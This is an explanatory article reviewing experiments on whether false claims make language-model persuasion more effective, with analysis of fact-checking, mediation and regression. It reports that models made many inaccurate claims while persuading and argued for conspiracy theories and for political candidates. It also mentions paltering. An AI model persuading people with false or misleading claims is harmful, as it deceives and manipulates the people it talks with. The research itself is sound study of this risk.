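# Whether false claims make language model messages more persuasive

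## What it would mean for false claims to persuade

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's opinions in written conversation. Researchers measure the change by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after a model argues with them. In several of these experiments, whatever made the models more persuasive also led them to make more false claims. But the false claims may not have contributed to the persuasion. They may only have accompanied something else that did, above all the number of factual claims in a model's messages.

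A chatbot might argue for a policy, such as a new high-speed railway, by making twenty factual claims over a few minutes, fourteen of them true and six false. If the reader's support rises by ten points on a 0–100 scale, a proportional share for the false claims would be three points, but this assumes that all the claims were equally persuasive and that nothing else in the conversation affected the reader's support. The false claims might have contributed nothing, if the reader skimmed past them, or most of the ten points, if they were the striking ones. Measuring their contribution means comparing this conversation with one that lacks them, and the result depends heavily on whether that other conversation has six true claims in their place or just the original fourteen.

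### How the experiments work

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political statements. The 76,977 participants were all adults in the UK, and people who joined more than one experiment were counted each time. Each participant was randomly assigned a statement, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Before and after a conversation with a language model, they answered the same three questions about the statement on 0–100 scales: whether they supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences.

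Between the two sets of answers, most people talked to a model that was trying to persuade them. A smaller control group had no persuasive conversation, and most of its members chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as dogs, cats or phones. Random assignment determined who was in each group, which model tried to persuade each person, and which of eight sets of instructions that model followed. The persuasive conversations ran for two to ten turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes.

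Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, before the conversations, so a difference afterwards must come from the conversations themselves. The control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as people answering a little differently the second time they see a question. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement, in points on the 0–100 scale, between the people a model tried to persuade and the control group.

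In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either that the theory was true ("bunking") or that it was false ("debunking"). The study had no control group because earlier work had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted with a model about something unrelated. It therefore measured persuasion as the change from each person's own earlier answer. It also included only people who had rated their belief between 25 and 75, and so had room to move in either direction. For these reasons, its effects are not quite comparable to effects measured against a control group.

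A fact-checkable claim is a statement in a message that someone could check against evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o list the fact-checkable claims in each message. It left out common knowledge and kept the place, date and source so that each claim made sense on its own. The number of such claims in a conversation is its information density. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored the accuracy of each of the 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short explanation and links to its sources.

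A false claim, in that study, is one with a score of 50 or less. Costello and colleagues use a lower cut-off, a score under 40, and count only concrete claims that support the side the model was arguing for. A claim with a score of 45 would be false in one study and not in the other, so a percentage of false claims means little without its cut-off. Neither definition requires a lie, so a model that repeats an outdated statistic makes a false claim, just as one that invents a study does.

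A language model both counts the claims and scores their accuracy, so Hackenburg and colleagues checked its results against those of two professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers assessed 198 messages, chosen to range evenly from few claims to many and from inaccurate to accurate. The model's figures correlated with the average of the two fact-checkers' figures at r = 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The fact-checkers agreed with each other less, at 0.78 for the number of claims and 0.67 for accuracy, though an average of two people's figures is steadier than either person's alone and so easier to match.

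These figures are good for comparing large groups of conversations, but less reassuring about any single claim. The check compared whole messages, all from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The correlation could also be high even if the scorer marked everything somewhat too harshly or too leniently, which could put some claims on the wrong side of the cut-off at 50.

The example of the twenty claims is invented, but it is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues observed. They estimated that in the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.5 fact-checkable claims per conversation, of which 30.0 percent were inaccurate. The persuasive effect was 15.9 points relative to the control group.

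### Two causal pictures

Suppose a developer gives a chatbot the information prompt, which tells it to persuade by presenting a lot of facts and evidence. The chatbot becomes more persuasive, and it also makes more false claims. Two causal explanations could account for both changes.

```
Falsehood as a by-product

  prompt or training --> more claims --> persuasion
                              |
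                              v
                      more false claims

Falsehood as part of the cause

  prompt or training --> more claims --> persuasion
                              |              ^
                              v              |
                      more false claims -----+
```

If false claims are only a by-product, messages become more persuasive because they contain more claims. To make more claims, the model has to draw on a wider range of material, and more of it turns out to be wrong, but readers respond to a false claim just as they would to a true one. The other possibility is that false claims also contribute to persuasion themselves, so that a false claim helps persuade readers in a way that a true claim in its place would not have.

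On the by-product picture, the six false claims about the railway may have influenced people a lot, as six more apparent facts in favor of the policy, but their being false made no difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models and prompts that persuaded people most also tended to produce more false claims. The researchers write that this pattern is equally consistent with inaccurate claims being "either a byproduct or cause" of the gain in persuasion, and they ran further tests to tell the two apart.

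It is not obvious how false claims could make a message more persuasive, since readers usually cannot tell that they are false. Costello and colleagues argue that people cannot check what a model tells them during a conversation, so they respond to anything that looks like a fact. If that is right, a false claim can gain an advantage only through its content. A model that is free to invent can supply a rounder number, a more damning document, or a study that settles the exact point in dispute. But the same researchers point out that someone arguing for a true conclusion has more evidence to draw on, and that this evidence is more compelling. False claims might even make a message less persuasive, if readers do sometimes notice them. The additional arrow could therefore represent a gain or a loss in persuasion, and the by-product picture is the case where it represents no effect.

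### Four comparisons

Researchers have reported results that bear on four ways to remove the six false claims from a conversation or correct them for the reader. The first is to replace each false claim with a true one, which keeps the total at twenty. The second is to delete the six claims, leaving fourteen. The third is to instruct the model to be accurate before the conversation starts, without otherwise controlling what it says. The fourth is to leave the conversation unchanged and correct the false claims afterwards.

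Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose eight of the ten points come from the factual claims and two from other things, such as the chatbot's tone. In the by-product version, every claim adds 0.4 points, whether true or false. In the version where falsehood is part of the cause, a true claim adds 0.25 points and a false one adds 0.75. Both versions give ten points for the original conversation (20 × 0.4 + 2 in the first, 14 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.75 + 2 in the second), so nobody could tell them apart from that conversation alone.

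Two of the comparisons need further assumptions. Suppose that the chatbot, when told to be accurate, makes fifteen claims, one of them false, and that in one conversation in ten it does not argue for the railway and has no effect. Suppose also that a reader who learns of the six false claims discards them and discounts the remaining fourteen by a quarter because they trust the source less.

| | What the reader has to go on | Effect if falsehood is a by-product | Effect if falsehood is part of the cause |
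|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 14 true claims, 6 false | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Replacement | 20 true claims | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Removal | 14 true claims | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Instruction to be accurate | 14 true claims, 1 false; no advocacy in a tenth of conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Later correction | 14 true claims, discounted by a quarter | 6.2 | 4.6 |

In the by-product column, the numbers were chosen so that falsehood adds nothing, but the effect still falls in every row except replacement. An experimenter who deleted the false claims and saw the effect drop from 10 points to 7.6 might conclude that falsehood persuades. The deleted claims did persuade, but any other claims would have worked as well. Only replacement cleanly separates the two versions, because it leaves the effect unchanged in the by-product version and lowers it by three points in the other.

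The effect of replacing a false claim with a true one can depend on which true claim is used. Suppose the chatbot said that the railway would cut journey times by 60 percent, when the real figure is 20 percent. Using the real figure makes the claim true but also weaker. Using a different true claim that is as impressive as the false one keeps the argument as strong. If the message becomes less persuasive in the first case but not in the second, the falsehood helped only by allowing a stronger claim than the facts about journey times would support, and a well-informed persuader could have done without it.

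A false claim will have an equally strong true alternative more often on some subjects than on others. Most disputes over railways have real evidence on both sides. But when Costello and colleagues checked the conspiracy theories that their participants had named, 91 percent scored as false, and a model that argues for such a theory may quickly run out of strong true claims. Replacing false claims with true ones could therefore leave a message just as persuasive on one topic and much less persuasive on the other, and the two results would not contradict each other.

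The invented numbers assume that each claim adds the same amount, and the result of removing claims depends on that assumption. A fifteenth reason may add little for a reader who has already heard fourteen, in which case deleting six claims reduces the message's effect by less than 2.4 points. The reduction may be larger if the rest of the argument depends on those six.

Comparing a model told to be accurate with one given no such instruction matters most to someone who runs a chatbot, because an operator can give that instruction. The comparison is a poor guide to what effect the false claims had, because the model can respond to the instruction in several ways at once. It may replace some false claims, drop others, turn to paltering (misleading people with statements that are each true), or stop arguing for its side. Costello and colleagues tested a truth constraint, an instruction that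 told the model to persuade with accurate and truthful arguments only. Under this constraint, the model did not argue for the conspiracy theory in 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Researchers call a model's willingness to argue for its assigned side compliance, and a drop in compliance lowers the average persuasive effect even if false claims are no more or less persuasive than true ones.

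Correction comes after the reader has formed an opinion, and it adds new material. In the correction that Costello and colleagues used after bunking, participants first read a notice that the AI might have given them false or fabricated information, then had a second conversation in which a fresh copy of a model rebutted each false claim. This took away some apparent facts, but it also gave participants counterarguments and a reason to distrust everything else the first chatbot had told them. Belief might therefore fall by more than the false claims had added. It might also fall by less, if people keep an opinion after forgetting or giving up the evidence that led them to it.

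### Why randomizing the prompt does not randomize the claims

The table assumes we know how much each claim changes the reader's opinion, but nobody knows this in a real conversation. Researchers have to estimate it, often with mediation analysis. Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, describes the method's purpose as learning how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and how much does not. Here the treatment is the prompt or the training, the mediator is the number of claims (or of false claims), and the outcome is the reader's opinion.

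In its simplest form, the method multiplies the number of claims a prompt adds by the change in agreement associated with each additional claim. Suppose the information prompt raises the number of claims from ten to twenty and the persuasive effect from six points to ten. Suppose also that, among people whose chatbots had the same prompt, each additional claim is associated with 0.3 points more agreement. Researchers would then attribute three of the four additional points to the ten additional claims (10 × 0.3 = 3) and the remaining point to something else.

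The figure of ten additional claims is more trustworthy than the 0.3 because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. The 0.3 comes from comparing people within a group who heard different numbers of claims, and those numbers were not randomly assigned. Participants could end the conversation early or carry on for up to ten turns. Someone with an interest in railways may ask more questions, hear more claims as a result, and also be more open to changing their mind. The claims would then look more persuasive than they are. This problem is usually called *confounding*. *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that, in general, a common factor may affect both the mediator and the outcome even when the treatment is random.

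Comparing conversations that contain more and fewer false claims can mislead in either direction about whether those claims persuade. A skeptical reader who keeps objecting may push the chatbot toward arguments with less support, where it makes more false claims, and may be hard to persuade whatever it says. False claims would then look ineffective even if they worked. On other topics, good evidence may be scarce and most people may have no firm opinion, so false claims and large shifts in opinion could occur in the same conversations without one causing the other.

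The standard method deals with all this by assuming that the mediator is as good as randomly assigned, once the analysis accounts for the treatment and for what the researchers knew about each person beforehand. Small considers this assumption often implausible because the experiment did not randomize the mediator. According to *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010), no direct test can settle whether the assumption holds, even in a randomized experiment, so researchers should always examine how much their results would change if it failed.

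Hackenburg and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing prompts instead of people. For each of their eight prompts, they took the average number of claims and the average opinion afterwards, and looked at whether the two rose together. Curious and skeptical readers are spread evenly across the prompts, so differences between readers can't explain the pattern, though other differences between the prompts still could. The information prompt asks for facts, but it also tells the model to explain abstract ideas with analogies, deal with common misconceptions, and build a logical case without emotional appeals. If readers found those things persuasive, their effect would look like an effect of the number of claims.

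The difficulty is greater for false claims, because a prompt that adds claims tends to add true and false ones together, which makes their effects hard to separate. To settle the question, an experiment would need to randomly show each reader either the true or the false version of each claim while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. That is hard to arrange when a model writes every reply in response to what the person has just written. Researchers can, however, intervene on the claims more directly than by changing the model's general persuasion strategy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limited a model to the message length and writing speed of human debaters, so its replies were about 50 words long, compared with nearly 300 for an unrestricted model. Such a limit reduces the amount of information by design,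 but it doesn't separate the effect of false claims from that of true ones.

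## What is lost when factual claims of any kind are removed

A false claim can help persuade a reader simply because it looks like one more fact. The size of this effect depends on how persuasive factual claims are, true or false. Three teams have tested this by having language models make fewer factual claims, or hardly any.

### Debunking without the facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examines why a conversation with a chatbot can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory. In two experiments, 2,193 American adults described a theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model summarized each answer in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating of at least 50. A model then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, and participants rated the sentence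 again. The study measured persuasion as the drop from each person's first rating to their second.

The first experiment, with 1,290 people, compared a baseline conversation with seven variants, three of which changed what the model said. In the No Facts condition, the prompt told the model to persuade without counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason. The model still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. In the Concise condition, it had to keep its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive. In the Just-the-Facts condition, it had to inform people about the evidence instead of trying to persuade them.

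| Condition | Words from the model per conversation | Factual claims | Specific empirical claims | Fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,226 | 26.2 | 12.5 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just-the-Facts | 1,340 | 33.2 | 17.7 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| No Facts | 829 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

One language model extracted the factual claims from the messages, and another sorted them into types. The total includes vague statements and background information, such as the fact that federalism divides power between national and state governments. Specific empirical claims are concrete statements about events, records, findings or physical evidence. They are the closest type to what other studies count as fact-checkable claims.

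Only the No Facts prompt substantially weakened the effect. Belief fell by an estimated 7.2 points less than in the baseline (interval 2.8 to 11.4), a loss of about two thirds of the effect. The remaining 3.8 points may overstate what the model achieved without facts, because the first experiment had no control group. In the second experiment, people who chatted with a model about an unrelated topic also lowered their belief, by 1.4 points. The gap between the baseline and No Facts was wider among participants whose theory a web-searching model labeled false or mostly false. Their belief fell by 13.4 points in the baseline and by 2.9 with No Facts.

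The Concise prompt removed about a third of the claims and half of the words, but belief fell an estimated 2.7 points more than in the baseline, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. If each of the baseline's claims had contributed equally to the 7.2 points lost under No Facts, removing a third of them should have made the fall in belief about 2.3 points smaller, which is outside that interval. But short replies may also be easier to read, which could have made up for a loss from having fewer claims. The model also cut selectively, building much less rapport than in the baseline but rebutting the person's reasons only slightly less.

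In the second experiment, some participants read a single message tailored to their theory instead of having a conversation. The message contained an average of 18.8 claims, against 42.6 in the full conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the single message and 14.6 after the conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimate that the single message kept 79 percent of the conversation's effect relative to the control group, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. Removing more than half of the claims, along with any chance to reply, therefore probably reduced the effect by about a fifth and may not have reduced it at all.

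### The same instruction in two elections

Conspiracy theories might be a special case, since strong evidence against many of them is easy to find. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues gave some models a similar instruction, to avoid facts, evidence and reason-based strategies when talking with voters. Before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The analyses covered about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

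In Canada, the shift toward Mark Carney dropped from 4.6 points to 2.0 when the model avoided facts, and the shift toward Pierre Poilievre dropped from 5.2 to 2.5. In Poland, the shift toward Rafał Trzaskowski dropped from 5.2 points to 1.9, and the shift toward Karol Nawrocki dropped from 5.2 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The simple average loss across the four was 3.3 points out of 5.0, again about two thirds, although the effects were much smaller to begin with and the subject was quite different.

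The results for voting intentions are less uniform. In Canada, the model raised the share intending to vote for Poilievre by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 without. The difference between the two strategies was not statistically clear for Carney or for either candidate in the first round in Poland.

According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This probably does not explain the loss, because they knew it whether or not the AI used facts. In the debunking experiment, people warned of this also lowered their belief by about as much as people who were not.

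One result from Poland suggests that telling the model not to use facts did more than remove them. When the model argued for Nawrocki without facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points toward his opponent. An empty message should not have moved them, so something in the factless advocacy seems to have put them off. In the debunking experiment, the model also replaced facts with other material, including stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims. Comparing these messages with factual ones measures the benefit of facts over whatever the model uses instead, which could be larger than their benefit over no message at all.

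### An AI held to human length and speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reduced the number of claims without forbidding them, by limiting message length and writing speed. This was part of a larger comparison between AI and human persuaders, who held 18,978 text conversations. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

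Three of the four experiments measured agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a 0–100 scale, compared with a control group that discussed a neutral topic. The fourth measured donations to charity. In the three policy experiments, the models followed the information prompt. The AI was more persuasive than every human group, including the elite debaters, who had chosen the policy positions and spent about eight paid hours researching them. It beat the debaters by 4.6 points.

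The second experiment tested whether this advantage depended on how much the AI could write. The unrestricted AI replied in under a second. The constrained version took about 92 seconds and its replies were less than a fifth as long, close to the debaters' pace and length. Conversations with the two versions had nearly the same number of turns (6.5 and 6.4).

The constraint cut fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced persuasion by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). The unrestricted AI's effect was about 14 points compared with the control group, so the constrained version kept roughly 70 percent of the effect with about a third of the claims.

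That left the constrained AI exactly as persuasive as the human debaters, 43 of whom had returned for this experiment after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters made fewer than half as many claims as the constrained AI, so either they chose their claims better or something other than claims also helped them persuade people. Coaching raised their number of claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that they went from about three to between four and five. It increased their persuasiveness by only 1.0 point, with an interval that included zero.

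### How the effect falls as claims disappear

The experiments removed different amounts of factual content, and the effect did not fall in proportion.

| Condition | Claims lost | Share of the effect lost | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 32% | None detected | Half the words, less rapport |
| Single message | 56% | About 21% | No conversation |
| Constrained AI | About 68% | About 30% | Short replies, long delays |
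| No Facts | 73% (94% of specific empirical claims) | About 65% | No reasoning or sources; more stories and appeals to feeling |
| No-facts instruction to voters | Not given; told to avoid all facts | About 66%, averaged over four candidates | No reasoning |

The percentages come from different countries, topics and methods of counting, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, the constrained AI and the No Facts condition lost similar shares of their claims, but No Facts lost about twice as much of its effect. The constrained AI still had a dozen checkable facts to use. The No Facts model made fewer than one specific empirical claim per conversation, and almost half of its remaining claims were definitions or background that had no bearing on whether the theory was true. Whether people heard any relevant evidence at all apparently mattered more than whether they heard twelve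 pieces of it or thirty-seven.

This fits a pattern in which the first few claims add the most persuasion and each later claim adds less. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and plotted persuasion against the number of claims on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that plot accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between the groups. If the relationship has this shape, going from five claims to ten adds as much persuasion as going from twenty to forty, and removing a few claims from a conversation that contains many reduces persuasion only slightly.

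These results allow a rough estimate of the effect of deleting only the false claims. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, just under seven of the 22.5 claims per conversation (30 percent) were inaccurate. The constrained AI made about 25 fewer claims and was 4.2 points less persuasive, a loss of 0.17 points per claim. At that rate, deleting seven claims would reduce persuasion by 1.1 points. On the logarithmic curve, the same experiment implies a loss of 2.6 points each time the number of claims is halved, so deleting 30 percent would reduce persuasion by 1.3 points. Using the 2025 study's own estimate of 0.30 points per additional claim, the reduction would be 2.0 points.

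The persuasive effect in those conditions was 15.9 points, so all three figures are between 7 and 13 percent of it. If only a fifth of the claims were false, the loss would be between 0.8 and 1.4 points. If every claim contributed equally to the effect, the false ones would account for 20 to 30 percent of it, so deleting them would probably reduce the effect by much less than their share of the claims. This estimate assumes that the false claims are as persuasive as the true claims around them.

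The debunking conversations suggest that removing factual claims loses even less persuasive effect. Across 1,963 conversations from both experiments, each additional specific empirical claim was associated with almost no change in how far belief fell (−0.003 points, interval −0.10 to 0.09). Nobody randomized the number of claims within a condition, so the confounding described earlier could hide a real benefit. But the interval makes a slope like 0.30 unlikely, so the number of claims may matter less for debunking than for arguments about policy.

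### What else the experiments removed

Both no-facts instructions barred reasoning as well as facts, so the loss of two thirds reflects the removal of both. Some evidence suggests that reasoning matters in its own right. In the debunking conversations, belief fell further when a larger share of the claims were inferences, such as the point that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for decades. A 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with an additional fall of 1.5 points, while the share of specific empirical claims showed no clear relationship. The model also did not always follow the ban on reasoning. In one No Facts conversation, it asked the participant to imagine a worldwide group keeping a secret for centuries when a few friends can hardly keep one, and the person's belief dropped from 75 to 50.

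Costello, Pennycook and Rand also had a language model rate how heavily each opening message relied on each of 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five broader types. The type most strongly associated with a fall in belief was factual and reasoned rebuttal, which means giving evidence against the person's specific claims, offering other explanations for the same events, and pointing out flaws in the logic. Within each condition, messages with more of this rebuttal contained slightly fewer specific empirical claims (r = −0.19), possibly because a good rebuttal needs only the few facts that answer what the person believes. Citing sources and experts was also associated with a larger fall in belief, and messages that did this more contained more of those claims.

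The researchers warn that the No Facts and Concise conditions "do not bracket a minimum effective dose", because the No Facts conversations were longer than the Concise ones and different in kind. We therefore can't infer that the number of claims a message needs lies between 7 and 18. With this sample, the study also had a good chance of detecting a difference between a variant and the baseline only if that difference was at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect.

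Constraining the AI changed the length and delay of its replies as well as the number of claims, so the effect on persuasion may not come from the claims alone. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply may be tedious, and people enjoyed the constrained conversations less, by 6.4 points on a 0–100 scale, and felt less understood, by 6.8. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by more, about 11.8 points each. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that the constraint worked mainly by reducing information. When they included both the number of claims and the number of words in one analysis, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

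However, people who say they heard weaker arguments may just be reporting that they were less persuaded. The researchers suggest that the unrestricted AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less time to think of objections. If so, some of the 4.2-point difference came from giving people more time to think, and the loss per claim is less than 0.17 points.

The loss of persuasiveness from deleting false claims could also be larger than these estimates. A model that has to be brief can keep its best material, as the Concise model seems to have done, but someone deleting false claims has to remove all of them, including any that the rest of the argument depends on.

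The effect of removing claims also depends on the subject. About 70 percent of the theories in the first debunking experiment were false or mostly false, so the evidence usually supported the model's position, and it could lose a third of its claims and still have plenty of strong ones. A model arguing for one of those theories would have far fewer strong claims left after the same cut.

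## Comparing true and false claims with the number of claims held fixed

If false claims persuade as well as true ones, deleting the false claims from the most persuasive conversations would reduce the effect by roughly one or two points. Researchers can test that assumption without rewriting any conversations. They can compare groups of conversations that have similar numbers of claims but different numbers of false ones, and check whether people's opinions changed more in the groups with more false claims.

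### One equation for replacement and removal

The numbers of claims rarely match exactly, so researchers use regression, a method that finds the equation that best fits the data. Here the equation contains two counts:

```
effect = a + b × (false claims) + c × (all claims)
```

The second count includes false claims as well as true ones. The coefficient c is the change in the effect when the total rises by one and the number of false claims stays the same. That happens only when the additional claim is true, so c is the value of a true claim, in points. An additional false claim raises both counts by one, so its value is b + c. The difference between a false claim and a true one is therefore b. Splitting the total into T true claims and F false ones gives the same result:

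```
effect = a + b × F + c × (T + F)
       = a + c × T + (b + c) × F
```

Replacing a false claim with a true one lowers the effect by b. Deleting it lowers the effect by b + c.

In the by-product version of the invented railway conversation, b is 0 and c is 0.4. In the version where falsehood is part of the cause, b is 0.5 and c is 0.25. Replacing the six false claims with true ones then reduces persuasion by 6 × 0.5 = 3 points, and deleting them reduces it by 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.

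If b is zero, a false claim adds c points, just as a true claim would. If b is between −c and zero, a false claim still persuades people, but less than a true one does. If b equals −c, a false claim has no effect, and if b is below −c, it makes the message less persuasive.

### What the 2025 regressions found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fitted this equation to the average change in agreement in each randomized condition, meaning each combination of model, prompt, training and use of personal information. They counted a claim as false if its accuracy score was 50 or less. They analyzed four sets of conversations separately, two from the first experiment and one each from the second and third. The first experiment included a conversation with one of 13 models and then one with GPT-4o on another issue.

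| Conversations | True claim, c (95% interval) | Difference, b (95% interval) | False claim, b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 13 models | 1.21 (1.00 to 1.43) | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) | −2.24 |
| First experiment, GPT-4o only | 0.43 (0.00 to 0.87) | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) | 0.23 |
| Second experiment | 0.49 (0.27 to 0.72) | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) | 0.14 |
| Third experiment | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.41) | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) | 0.01 |

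If false claims were more persuasive than true ones, b would be positive. All four estimates of b are negative. The researchers take this as some evidence that the false claims were a by-product.

However, the results don't show that b is zero either, since two of the four intervals lie entirely below zero. In the third experiment, each additional true claim was associated with 0.31 more points of agreement, and each additional false claim with almost none. Taken literally, this means the false claims had almost no effect, and the model would have been more persuasive if it had replaced them with true ones. But the last column is the sum of the estimates of b and c, so its margin of error depends on how their errors are related, which we can't work out from the separate intervals.

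The two intervals that include zero differ greatly in how large an effect they rule out. In the second experiment, the upper limit for b is 0.18 points, so a false claim could still persuade up to about a third more than a true one. In the GPT-4o conversations, the upper limit is 3.66 points per false claim, which would be a very large effect. That regression had little chance of detecting an effect, because it compared only 16 conditions (eight prompts, each with and without personal information about the participant), and GPT-4o was fairly accurate, so the number of false claims probably differed little between conditions.

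### How b can be negative when falsehood makes no difference

The estimate of −3.45 is too large to be the effect of falsehood alone. It would mean that replacing one false claim with a true one added three and a half points, when a whole conversation typically moved people by about nine. A more likely explanation is that the 13 models differed in general ability. Only 40 percent of the claims from the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, were accurate, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4o. Larger models were also more persuasive. Among those the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in the computation used to build the model added 1.83 points. A very small model gets facts wrong, but it probably also argues less clearly and responds less well to what people write. All of this makes it less persuasive, and the regression attributes the loss to its false claims.

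A second problem could affect all four sets. The equation assumes that every additional true claim adds the same amount, but evidence from shorter and longer messages suggests that later claims add less than early ones. Suppose that each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points, whether or not the claims are true.

| All claims | False claims | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6.0 |
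| 10 | 2 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 6 | 11.2 |

The equation fits these three invented conditions exactly when a is 3.4, c is 0.78 and b is −1.3. Each false claim appears to be worth 1.3 points less than a true one, although falsehood had no effect, because the condition with the most claims also has the largest share of false ones. The effect levels off in that condition for a different reason, but the equation can represent the leveling off only as a result of false claims.

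The real experiments also combined more claims with a higher share of false ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that 16.0 percent of claims were false in the average condition, which had 5.6 claims per conversation, and 30.0 percent in the most persuasive conditions, which had 22.5. The bias could also produce a negative estimate when false claims really are more persuasive than true ones. If each false claim in the invented table added 0.5 points more than a true one, the regression would still give a b of −0.8. The negative estimates are therefore weaker evidence against such an advantage than their narrow intervals suggest.

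### Accurate claims predict persuasion less well than all claims

The later comparison between AI and expert human persuaders avoids part of this problem because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for the number of claims, which allows the effect to level off. Across their 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

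The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, which suggests that the false claims did some of the persuading. If they had no effect, including them in the count would only have added noise. The researchers also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This would put b close to zero in the equation, meaning that a false claim would persuade about as much as a true one. Comparing the two counts is useful because they did not simply rise and fall together. Accuracy varied a lot between the groups, with some models more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate.

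This disagrees with a literal reading of the third experiment from 2025, where false claims seemed to add nothing to persuasion. The straight-line equation may explain part of the disagreement, since it can make false claims look less persuasive than they are. Neither study suggests that falsehood makes a claim more persuasive, but they differ on whether a false claim is as persuasive as a true one or less so.

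The gap between 89 and 75 percent is uncertain because it is based on 13 data points, and one or two unusual groups could have produced it. If we treat the groups as a random sample, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 67 to 97 percent for all claims and from 36 to 92 percent for accurate claims. The overlap doesn't prove that the two predictors are equally good, since both come from the same groups.

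Measurement error might also explain part of this result. A language model only has to find the claims to count them all, but to count the accurate ones it also has to judge each claim correctly, which adds a second source of error. A count with more errors predicts less well, so the number of accurate claims could have predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, even if only the accurate claims had any persuasive effect.

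Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible reasons why messages with more claims tend to be more persuasive, but their data cannot distinguish among them. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect. More claims may make a person more likely to hear the argument they are most receptive to. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

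How removing false claims affects people depends on which explanation is right. If people respond to the number of arguments, a false claim works as well as any other, and deleting six out of twenty makes the case look somewhat weaker. If each person is usually persuaded mainly by one argument, deleting six claims makes no difference to most people and a large difference to those who were convinced by one of the six. Replacing the six would then preserve the effect only if the new claims persuaded those people equally well. The average loss of persuasion could be the same under both explanations.

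### Less accurate advocates in three elections

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues provide a different kind of comparison, because the models were less accurate when arguing for some candidates than for others. The researchers had an online language model check the claims, and a politically balanced group of people checked a sample. The referees wrote that the model arguing for Donald Trump before the 2024 US election made more inaccurate statements than the one arguing for Kamala Harris (their reports are published under the manuscript's title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, 2025). After the researchers added the Canadian and Polish experiments, the referees again noted that inaccuracies were more common in arguments for right-leaning candidates.

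If false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, the less accurate advocates might have persuaded more people. The table shows how much each advocate raised the share of people who said they would vote for its candidate, compared with people whose model argued for the rival. The Canadian and Polish figures come from conversations in which the model was free to use facts, and the Polish figures are for the first round.

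| Election | Left or center candidate | Right-leaning candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris, 3.1 points (1.8 to 4.4) | Trump, 2.2 points (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Carney, 8.4 points (5.1 to 11.8) | Poilievre, 9.8 points (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, 9.5 points (4.5 to 14.4) | Nawrocki, 6.3 points (2.2 to 10.3) |

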